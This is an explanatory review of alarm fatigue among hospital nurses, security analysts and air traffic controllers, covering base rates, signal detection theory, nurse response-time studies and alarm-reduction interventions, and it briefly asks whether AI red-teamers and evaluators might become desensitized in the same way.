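# Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security operations, and whether AI safety staff become desensitized in the same way

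## What alarm fatigue is and why people stop responding to alerts

Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts among people who receive many that need no action. The best-known cases come from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound at all hours and most alarms need no action. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, complain of the same problem when harmless events trigger many warnings. People usually say "alarm" for a bedside device and "alert" for software. In both fields, the worry is that someone who has checked several hundred warnings and found nothing will respond late, or not at all, to a real one.

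Alarm fatigue might also affect people who read alarming AI output for a living. AI developers employ red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that someone can find and fix the fault. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, and read the results. Incident reviewers decide what a flagged event involving a model means and whether anyone should act on it. People in all three jobs look at material that seems bad day after day and judge whether it matters.

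Alarm fatigue is an outcome that several different processes can produce. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition; many offered only a loose description. Their proposed working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain, desensitization and reduced responsiveness. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* defines the condition as desensitization but explains it by distrust. Measurement has not resolved the ambiguity either. Of the 27 methods that Michels and colleagues counted, 16 were questionnaires. A high score on a questionnaire shows that a nurse feels worn down by alarms, but not whether she has stopped noticing them, stopped believing them or run out of time to answer them, and a hospital would need to do something different in each case.

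### False alarms and base rates

A false alarm is an alert for an event that did not happen, as when a monitor signals a stopped heart because a lead has slipped off the patient's chest. A nonactionable alarm requires no action, either because it is false or because the event is real but unimportant. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* gives the example of a dip in oxygen or a change in heart rate that corrects itself within seconds. The monitor measured correctly, but the nurse had nothing to do. An override means dismissing a software warning and going ahead. Overrides can be right or wrong, so a high override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue.

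The positive predictive value of an alert system is the share of its alerts that are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that this share is often low even when the detector is very sensitive and has a very strict threshold.

Suppose 100,000 events pass a detector and 100 of them are real. The detector catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

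| | Real events | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alert | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 95 divided by 2,093, or about 4.5%. Whoever answers these alerts will open about 22 for each real event. If each alert takes ten minutes, finding one real event takes more than three and a half hours.

Catching more real events would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 100 would have a positive predictive value of only 4.8%. To make half the alerts true, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to just under 0.1%, a twentyfold improvement. If real events were ten times as common, 32% of the unchanged detector's alerts would be true. So few alerts are true mainly because real events are so rare, and even a good detector can overwhelm its users with false alerts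 when it watches for something that almost never happens.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard tool in psychology for analysing judgements of the form "is it there or not?". Picture a reviewer who forms an impression of how bad each alert looks. Real events look worse on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. She acts on anything that looks worse than a certain level, and that level is her decision threshold. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell the two groups apart. Theorists write it d′ and calculate it as

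d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real events on which she acts, F is the share of false ones on which she acts, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. (The detector in the example has a d′ of about 3.7, which is excellent.)

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 might act on 84% of real events and 16% of false ones. A year later, she misses more real events. If her threshold for acting has risen by one unit, she now acts on 50% of real events and about 2% of false ones. Her d′ is still 2, so she can tell them apart as well as before, but she needs stronger evidence to act. If her d′ has instead dropped to 1, with her threshold still midway between the two groups, she acts on 69% of real events and 31% of false ones. She misses more real events in both cases, but she acts on fewer false alerts in the first and more in the second, so someone who counts only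 the misses can't tell which change has occurred.

The distinction matters because a higher threshold can be perfectly rational. For a person who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, the theory gives a rule. She should act when the evidence is more likely to come from a real event than from a false one by at least this factor:

(false alerts ÷ true alerts) × (cost of a needless response ÷ cost of a miss)

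In the worked example there are 21 false alerts for each true one. If a needless response and a miss are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should respond only when the evidence favours a real event by at least 21 to 1. She will miss about 70% of real events, but no other threshold would give her fewer errors overall.

Misses and needless responses are seldom equally harmful. If a miss is a hundred times as harmful, then under the rule the same reviewer should act on about 96% of the true alerts and about 41% of the false ones. So whether her dismissals are reasonable depends on how much harm a miss does and who suffers it. Each needless check takes a nurse's time from other patients, while a miss harms the patient whose alarm was ignored. A threshold that suits the person answering the alarms may therefore be far too high for everyone else, even if she is as alert as ever.

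### Five explanations for the same behaviour

Learned discounting, often called the cry-wolf effect, is the explanation most closely tied to this arithmetic. People respond less because they have learned that most alerts are false. If this is right, the response rate should depend on the share of alerts that are true, not on how many alerts there are, and it should recover once the detector improves. The remedy would be to remove false alerts, or at least to tell staff which alerts to trust.

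*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) is a book-length study of how warnings lose credibility when the danger never arrives. In an earlier experiment, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable electric shock and used heart rate to measure fear. Half of the group also worked on a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then showed less fear than those of the people who had only waited. That experiment included no false alarms, but it shows the method of this line of research, which used electric shock as the danger in the laboratory. *Cry Wolf* examined the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, the chance to take protective action, and whether explaining past false alarms could restore belief in the next one. However, a person who feels less fear at the tenth warning may still get up and check.

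*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested whether people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. In the experiment, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding coordination task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms had three levels of urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and sounds from civilian aircraft cockpits. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so when about a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all or nearly none.

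This is good evidence that people track how reliable alarms are, but weaker evidence that they respond wisely. Someone who knows only that a quarter of the alarms are true, and who answers a random quarter of them, makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the all-or-none minority had the better strategy. If a miss does great harm, matching is even worse. A person who did the same in the worked example would answer one alert in 22 and, choosing blindly, would catch about 4 of the 95 real events. That extrapolates well below the lowest reliability that Bliss and colleagues tested, and their participants were students in a laboratory who weren't responsible for patients. Even so, people who match will clearly miss a larger share of real events as alarms become less reliable.

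Habituation is a simpler process than discounting. A person's response to a stimulus fades because the stimulus repeats, regardless of what it means. This is the simplest form of desensitization, which is a reduced response to the same signal after repeated exposure. Habituation should occur even when every alarm is true, and it should wear off after a rest or when the sound changes. Designers who think habituation is the cause will therefore vary the sounds and repeat them less, rather than work on accuracy as they would for discounting.

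A person's intentions can affect habituation, even though the process seems automatic. *The effects of instructions on electrodermal habituation* (1983) measured the skin's electrical response to loud tones, some at 110 decibels. People told to ignore the tones responded less and habituated faster than people told to attend to them. A third group, given no instruction, behaved like the attentive group, so the difference probably came from the effort to ignore the tones. If the same holds on a ward, a nurse who has good reason to shut out a noisy monitor may habituate to it faster, and discounting and habituation would then reinforce each other.

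People who are overloaded have more alerts and other duties than they can handle, so they leave some alerts unanswered even if they still trust and notice them. If overload is the cause, responses should drop on busy shifts and recover as soon as the load falls. True alerts add to the load just as false ones do. More staff would help, and so would triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency to decide which get a full investigation. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) found that the difficulty of the main task and the importance of the alarm both changed how often, how fast and how accurately people responded. This dissertation reports the same number of students and the same three levels of reliability. The changes were statistically significant but modest, and most students still matched their responses to the reliability of the alarms.

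Outside the laboratory, overload is easy to confuse with habituation and discounting. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a study based on interviews with intensive care nurses, classifies several remarks as "cognitive overload", including two in which the nurses don't say they had too much to do. One nurse compares the process to tolerance, with a threshold for alarms that rises over time, which sounds like habituation. Another says that when a patient has been on the ward for days and the same alarm keeps sounding, she presses the button to silence it. She seems to have drawn a conclusion about that alarm, which is discounting.

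Even when there are no alarms to ignore, people who search x-rays, luggage or computer logs miss a target more often if it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers leads people to stop each search sooner.

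This explanation predicts that even rested, willing observers who trust the alerts will miss targets, and that this will happen without any false alerts. It also predicts a higher threshold for responding. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces both hits and false alarms, which suggests that people demand more evidence and also give up searching earlier. But rarity does not always make people report less. In prevalence-induced concept change, which Cox contrasts with the low-prevalence effect, people broaden their idea of the target as clear cases become scarce and begin to flag milder ones. Cox looks to feedback to explain the difference.

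Researchers disagree about how much of the rare-target effect comes from failing to find the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought that in many of the misses people had simply pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults complete 1,400 searches each, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays. Half of the participants could press a key to take back their previous answer. Participants without that key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as the tools became rarer. Those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Almost all the corrections (94.4%) were of misses, so these people had seen the tool and answered too fast. However, letting people correct their last answer has not removed the effect in searches of realistic x-ray images of luggage.

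It is also unclear how far these findings carry over to professionals. Fleck and Mitroff themselves cite a large 2003 radiology study in which rarity had no significant effect on the accuracy of trained readers, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while the students spent under three. But a searcher with a good overall detection rate may still be bad at finding rare kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%.

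Urging people to be careful and making them work more slowly do little to help here. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right. The bursts also produced more false alarms, as expected if they worked by lowering the threshold for reporting a target. The evidence on pairs of searchers conflicts, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that a second reader significantly reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task.

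Finally, emotional numbing is a change in feeling. Someone who sees distressing things every day comes to feel less about them, and perhaps less about the people involved. Numbing might extend beyond any one kind of alert and last after the shift ends, even if the person can still tell true alerts from false ones. Less exposure, rotation and support might reduce it, but better detectors would not. *The Effect of Alarm Fatigue on the Tendency to Make Medical Errors* cites studies that connect alarm fatigue in intensive care nurses with burnout and with depersonalization (a detached, impersonal attitude to patients). These associations don't establish which causes which, since a burnt-out nurse may well find alarms harder to bear. Numbing is the obvious kind of desensitization to expect in red-teamers who read cruel or violent output, and they could develop it without ever receiving an alert.

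### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

Evidence from aviation outside the laboratory suggests that false alarms don't always lead people to neglect alerts. Earlier simulator evidence had pointed to the usual cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a tracking task that simulated flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. When the warnings became less accurate, the pilots complied with them less and did better on the flying task. They seem to have shifted their effort from the unreliable warnings to flying, which is hard to describe as fatigue.

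Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied air traffic controllers at work. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. The researchers used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft did come too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses, or more aircraft too close together. They concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent.

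The radar tracks also suggest why. Controllers often acted before the alert came. They were already watching the aircraft, so they learned little from the alert and could still act correctly after they had stopped trusting it. The best hospital evidence comes from the response times of nurses in the corridor, who may have no sign other than the alarm that something is wrong behind a closed door.

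This finding comes from only five facilities, which are few for detecting a modest trend. It also may not carry over to systems whose alerts are nearly all false. Just over half of the alerts in the study were true, near the middle of the range that Bliss tested, and controllers may behave quite differently when true alerts are rare. Other studies found worse rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route control were nuisances. Their estimate is based partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't be used as evidence that controllers were right not to respond. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of operation of a West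 African control system and classed 313 of them as false.

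## Patient-monitor alarms and nurses' response times

### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor reads sensors on the patient: chest electrodes for the electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity), a probe for blood oxygen, and a cuff or a line in an artery for blood pressure. Software compares each reading with an upper and a lower limit. If the reading stays outside those limits for a few seconds, the monitor beeps or shows a message. Other software searches the ECG for dangerous heart rhythms. The monitor also gives a technical alarm when it can't get a usable signal from a sensor.

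The number of alarms depends heavily on the alarm limits and on the delay before an alarm sounds. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitors in a San Francisco cardiac unit raised 6,196 alarms for an ECG change that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. By the usual criterion, the change has to last at least a minute to count, but 91% of these alarms ended sooner. Turning over in bed can cause a brief change of this kind.

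Hospitals set default alarm limits for all patients, and nurses often leave them in place even when they don't suit a patient. One patient in the San Francisco study had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. Together with other alarms, these averaged 211 an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

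Movement causes false alarms by adding electrical noise to the ECG. Brushing one's teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. The monitors in San Francisco recorded seven leads, or views of the heart, but displayed only two. Sometimes the noise distorted every lead except one that was not on the screen, so a nurse who looked at the monitor would have seen what looked like a lethal rhythm.

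Loose or dried-out electrodes distort the trace too, but Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9% of false rhythm alarms. The problem was often the software. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart that they checked for a visible heartbeat, at least one lead showed one, and the monitor could have detected it by using all seven leads.

### How many alarms need a response

Drew and colleagues logged every alarm from the 77 beds of five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during the 31 days of March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

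Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six rhythm disturbances and found that 88.8% were false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeats produced very small signals in most of the leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms checked, so the overall figure depends heavily on that patient. The researchers did not check alarms for blood pressure, oxygen or breathing.

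Even true alarms seldom required treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Drew and colleagues used a guideline under which doctors don't treat it in hospital if it stops within 30 seconds. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for it, of which 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. These episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed all six patients.

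*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, includes 24 observational studies published up to April 2015. The share of actionable alarms, those that warranted special attention or treatment, ranged from under 1% to 36%. It was 20% to 36% on adult wards, 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, and 1% on the only children's ward studied.

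Part of that spread comes from how researchers counted. The review lists the San Francisco study at 0.3%, which is the 12 long episodes divided by the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Other teams counted any alarm that deserved a look as actionable. Often one person made the judgement and nobody checked it, and in some studies that person was the patient's own nurse. Only four of the 24 studies met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias. Still, none of the studies found that most alarms needed action, and only a very large counting error would change that.

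### Filming nurses in Philadelphia

A high rate of nonactionable alarms doesn't prove that they slow nurses' responses. To test this, researchers need to know when an alarm sounded, whether it needed action, when the nurse came, and how many nonactionable alarms the nurse had received beforehand. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues collected all of this on video at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in 2012 and 2013 for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*.

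The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, for 210 hours. Up to six cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which someone could look in. When recent alarm counts were available, the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had been in the top quarter for alarms over the previous four hours, so the sample leans towards patients with frequent alarms.

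A research assistant judged each alarm, and a physician then reviewed it. An alarm was valid if it correctly described the child's condition. A valid alarm was actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have but staff missed or misread it. Of the alarms about the children's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

The researchers measured response time from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in. They included only alarms of a potentially critical type that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Most alarms about a child's condition also sent the nurse's phone a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", but not the cause of the alarm. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

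For each alarm, they counted the nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. 647 alarms remained for analysis. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to 50% and 90% of them.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
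| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was shortest after 80 or more. The delay there appeared among the slowest responses, some of which took over an hour. If repetition had dulled the nurses' reaction to the sound, all their responses would probably have slowed. The ward nurses seem instead to have answered some alarms as promptly as ever and left others for much later. But only 58 ward alarms followed 80 or more nonactionable ones, and a few children could have produced most of them.

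Bonafide and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which response times rose steadily with exposure, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. The sample was too small for them to adjust for the nurse's workload or how ill the child was. This matters because a nurse may be slow to reach a child whose monitor alarms often because she is busy with another patient. They described their result as consistent with alarm fatigue and called for a larger study.

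Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports on the group's larger study, published that year. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit of the same hospital between July 2014 and November 2015. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the researchers could consider many influences at once, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

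Other things did. These are the adjusted median response times, in minutes:

| Circumstance | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | 1.2 (lethal heart rhythm) | 10.4 (anything else) |
| Nurse's assignment | 3.5 (one patient) | 10.6 (more than two patients) |
| Nurse's experience | 4.4 (under a year) | 8.8 (a year or more) |
| Earlier alarm from this child that needed action | 5.5 (yes) | 10.7 (no) |
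| Child on the complex care service | 5.3 (yes) | 11.1 (no) |
| Family in the room | 6.3 (no) | 11.7 (yes) |

Nurses' response time also grew by 15% with each hour worked, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour of the shift to 14.1 in the eighth, according to the trade publication McKnight's.

### Desensitization or sensible prioritising

Most of the differences in the second table are what one would hope to see if nurses were using what they know about the alarm and the child. They went fastest to the alarms most likely to mean death. They went sooner to children who had already needed help, and took longer if a parent was there to call for help. Bonafide's group proposed that nurses combine such clues to judge quickly how likely a child is to be in danger. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) likewise concludes that nurses rely on clinical details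 and context to decide how to respond.

The 2017 figures work out at about 21 alarms per child per hour. If a nurse had three such children and took one minute to check each alarm, she would need 64 minutes to check one hour's alarms. She would make about 235 checks for each alarm that needed action. The real burden is lighter because some alarms sound while a nurse is already at the bedside, but nurses still can't make a prompt visit for every alarm, even if the hospital expects it.

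Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of under one minute for actionable alarms and suggests that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. This is the best evidence that they had not become indifferent to alarms in general.

This result has two limitations. Fifty actionable alarms are too few to show how often nurses misjudge a real emergency. If nurses were dangerously late to one in every 50 such alarms, a study of this size would include only one case on average. The comparison may also make the nurses look better than they were. If the researchers defined actionable alarms as they had in 2015, an alarm counted if it led to treatment or should have. A nurse who arrives within a minute of a drop in oxygen may treat it, but if she arrives after ten minutes, the same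 drop may have corrected itself. Reviewers watching the video would probably class the alarm in the second case as nonactionable, even though the child had been just as ill.

Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the others, but the reason is unclear. Perhaps years of useless alarms had desensitized the more experienced nurses, or perhaps the new ones couldn't yet tell which alarms could wait. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether experienced nurses were slower to respond to actionable alarms in particular, and 50 such alarms spread over 38 nurses are too few to tell.

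The slowing over a shift is just as ambiguous, because tiredness and unfinished tasks build up along with the alarms. The number of recent nonactionable alarms made no difference in the 2017 study, so ordinary fatigue or a growing backlog is a more likely cause than habituation to the sound within a shift.

The same result is much weaker evidence against learned discounting. Nurses on a unit where more than 99% of alarms need no action will have learned this within weeks. They learn nothing new from another two hours of useless alarms, so their response times need not change. The 2017 study could miss a large effect of discounting because every nurse in it worked with roughly the same unreliable monitors. A better test would compare wards whose alarms differ in accuracy, as the study of air traffic controllers did, or follow the same nurses after the alarms improve.

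The 2017 study also did not retest the strongest earlier result, the tenfold difference from 2015, because that result came from intensive care and the later study filmed only a medical unit. The Philadelphia researchers have not shown that the intensive care result would disappear after adjustment for workload, although it is reasonable to suspect that it would.

There is little evidence beyond the 2015 Philadelphia study. Paine and colleagues reviewed 24 observational studies, nine of which looked at nurses' responses to alarms, but only two, including the Philadelphia study, tested whether nurses exposed to more alarms responded more slowly. The other, by Voepel-Lewis's group, timed nurses on an adult ward as they answered low-oxygen alarms. They took 57.6 seconds to reach patients in the highest quarter for number of alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the lowest quarter and 42.3 seconds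 for those in between. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Response time was associated with the total number of alarms but not with exposure to false alarms, which suggests that nurses slowed down more from overload than from distrust of the alarms.

By contrast, an older study in the same review found that nurses in a cardiac unit responded more slowly when a smaller share of their patients' alarms were valid, as learned discounting predicts. Overall, 17% of the unit's alarms were valid. But nurses with sicker patients also responded more slowly, and sicker patients take up more of a nurse's time. The other studies mostly show that responses vary widely by setting. Nurses in one intensive care unit responded to 93% of alarms, half of them within ten seconds, while nurses on one adult ward responded to 47%.

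A study of adult emergency departments is consistent with the Philadelphia finding that nurses still respond quickly to the most serious alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, extracted 396,011 alarms recorded on the servers of three Swedish hospitals in October and November 2023. About 86% were technical. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, which they had to do by hand at the bedside monitor, and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one.

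The median response time to high-severity alarms rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while the median for less severe alarms rose by one second for about every five. Technical alarms increased from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to about 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship is linear, those 250 extra alarms would delay the response to a severe alarm by about two seconds and to a less severe one by about 52. Staff under pressure seem to let less urgent alarms wait, as triage requires.

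However, pressing a button to confirm an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true. Busy hours also bring more patients, not just more alarms. Their interviews with 20 staff suggest another cause of slow responses. No one was assigned to watch the central screens, and one physician said that when the nurse was away, the others might not react because each thought the alarm was someone else's problem. An alarm can therefore go unanswered even if everyone in the room hears it, believes it and has time to respond.

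### Deaths after missed alarms

Patient deaths made alarm fatigue a national concern in the United States well before anyone had measured its effect on response times. The best-known death occurred at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 2010. The monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Investigators from the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, quoted by Drew and colleagues, took the nurses' failure to recall the alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue and said that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

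*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) cites 98 cases of harm in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012 that followed a wrong or late response to an alarm. The patient died in 80 of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has warned of deaths after staff silenced monitor alarms. In a 2013 alert on alarm safety, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related events. It made alarm safety a national goal in 2014.

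These reports show that alarms have sounded for patients who then died without timely help, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Four in five of the recorded cases ended in death, which can't be true of missed alarms in general. Hospitals probably report a missed alarm when the patient dies and seldom when the patient recovers. The total number of alarms over the same period is also unknown. The five San Francisco units alone produced more than 380,000 audible alarms in one month, so 98 cases nationwide over three and a half years could reflect either very rare harm or very poor reporting.

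The reports are even weaker evidence of what caused the late responses. A late response may result from a wrong setting, a staff shortage or an alarm too quiet to hear, and investigators who arrive after a death have to rely on people's memories to work out which it was. In the Boston case, staff may have heard the alarms and forgotten them, as people do with routine sounds, or may never have noticed them. Either could count as desensitization. But someone who heard the alarms and decided they were probably false would also have had little reason to remember them.

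### What nurses say about their own fatigue

Most of the recent research relies on nurses' own accounts of alarm fatigue rather than timing their responses. In the seven publications that Lewandowska and colleagues reviewed in 2020, 389 nurses answered questionnaires or gave interviews. In four surveys, between 77% and 98% of nurses said nuisance alarms were frequent, and similar majorities said these alarms reduced trust and led staff to turn alarms off inappropriately.

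In the same four surveys, nurses ranked nine obstacles to a good response. Frequent false alarms came first on average and too few staff came second, so the nurses blamed both distrust and overload. However, the questionnaire described the first obstacle as false alarms "which lead to reduced attention or response". A nurse who ranked false alarms high because they were a nuisance therefore also had to agree that they made people respond less, whether or not she had seen this happen.

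If exposure produces fatigue, nurses who work more shifts should report more of it. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* tested this with 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not score significantly higher than those who worked fewer (p = 0.32), but with so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023) had a larger sample of 400 nurses in Poland, though even a precise fatigue score doesn't measure how long a nurse takes to reach a patient.

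Nurses' self-reports can also conflict with observations from another hospital. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, many nurses in a newborn intensive care unit reported that they responded faster when parents were in the room. The Philadelphia cameras recorded slower responses when parents were present. Nurses may really respond differently in newborn intensive care, or they may better remember the times when a worried parent was watching them.

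Newer reviews have not established how nurses' feelings of alarm fatigue relate to their behavior. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that a heavier alarm load increases fatigue but lack evidence of how closely the two are related. A 2026 mapping review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, still examines how much alarm exposure affects nurses. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 11 interview-based studies covering 249 nurses, selecting only nurses who had experienced alarm fatigue. Their review can describe the experience, but it can't show how common it is or whether it delays care.

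The interviews are still useful because they contain details that a corridor camera would miss. One nurse described a patient whose monitor had given false low-oxygen alarms for several days. When it sounded again, the nurse heard it and thought about what it meant, but concluded that it was another false alarm, as it had been on every previous day. The nurse finished the task at hand and sent off a blood sample before checking the patient, who had turned blue from lack of oxygen.

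## How hospitals have tried to reduce alarms

Hospitals have worked mostly on the monitors, because telling nurses to take every alarm seriously doesn't reduce the number of false ones. They have changed the settings, improved the signal, stopped monitoring patients who don't need it, and had other people or software sort the alarms before a nurse hears them. They hope nurses will then answer the remaining alarms faster and fewer patients will be harmed. Most studies have only counted alarms, however, and reducing alarms doesn't necessarily make patients safer.

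### Wider limits and longer delays

Wider limits reduce alarms because many readings fall just outside the normal range. If the low-oxygen alarm is set to sound at a saturation of 85% instead of 90%, dips that end between those levels don't trigger it. Paine and colleagues, who also reviewed eight studies of remedies, describe a randomized trial of this change in a recovery room, where patients wake up after surgery. The lower limit reduced alarms by 61%, but 6% of the patients assigned to it had a true shortage of oxygen lasting more than a minute, compared with 2% of those with the standard limit. Presumably nurses had been using the alarm at 90% as a cue to rouse a drowsy patient or give oxygen before the level fell further. If so, some of the alarms that seemed unnecessary were preventing harm.

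Hospitals can also lengthen the delay before an alarm sounds. The researchers calculated from the recovery room data that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit. With the delay, staff would learn of every real event up to 15 seconds later, including a sudden, severe drop in oxygen. With the lower limit, a patient could stay at 87% for an hour without setting off an alarm. The delay looks safer for most patients, although the trial did not test it.

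Hospitals usually make smaller changes than this and make several together. In the intensive care unit described in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, staff lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% in February 2016 and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds. They had already silenced the alarm for a common kind of extra heartbeat. Combining changes makes sense on a ward, but researchers then can't tell how much each one contributed. Five of the eight studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed had this problem.

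### Better signals and fewer monitored patients

Some hospitals replace the electrodes every day, before they dry out. In one before-and-after study in the same review, daily replacement led to 46% fewer alarms per bed, though the researchers reported no statistical test. Another team compared disposable lead wires with reusable ones in a cluster randomized trial, which assigns treatments to whole groups of patients rather than individuals. The disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for a lost signal, but about the same number for electrical noise.

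A cleaner signal can reduce false alarms without hiding real events. But few of the false rhythm alarms in San Francisco came with a poor signal, so new electrodes would not have prevented most of them.

Doctors can also end monitoring for patients who no longer benefit from it. Paine and colleagues describe a hospital that redesigned its order form for telemetry, in which a small transmitter worn by the patient sends the heart trace to a central screen. Doctors had to give a reason for each order, and the form filled in the length of monitoring that a national guideline recommended. Telemetry use fell immediately and stayed lower. Cleveland Clinic introduced standard criteria for telemetry in 2014, but nuisance alarms still made up 49% of telemetry alarms outside its intensive care units in 2015, according to its paper *A bundled approach to reducing nuisance telemetry alarms*. Monitors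 can also have unsuitable settings for the patients who do need them.

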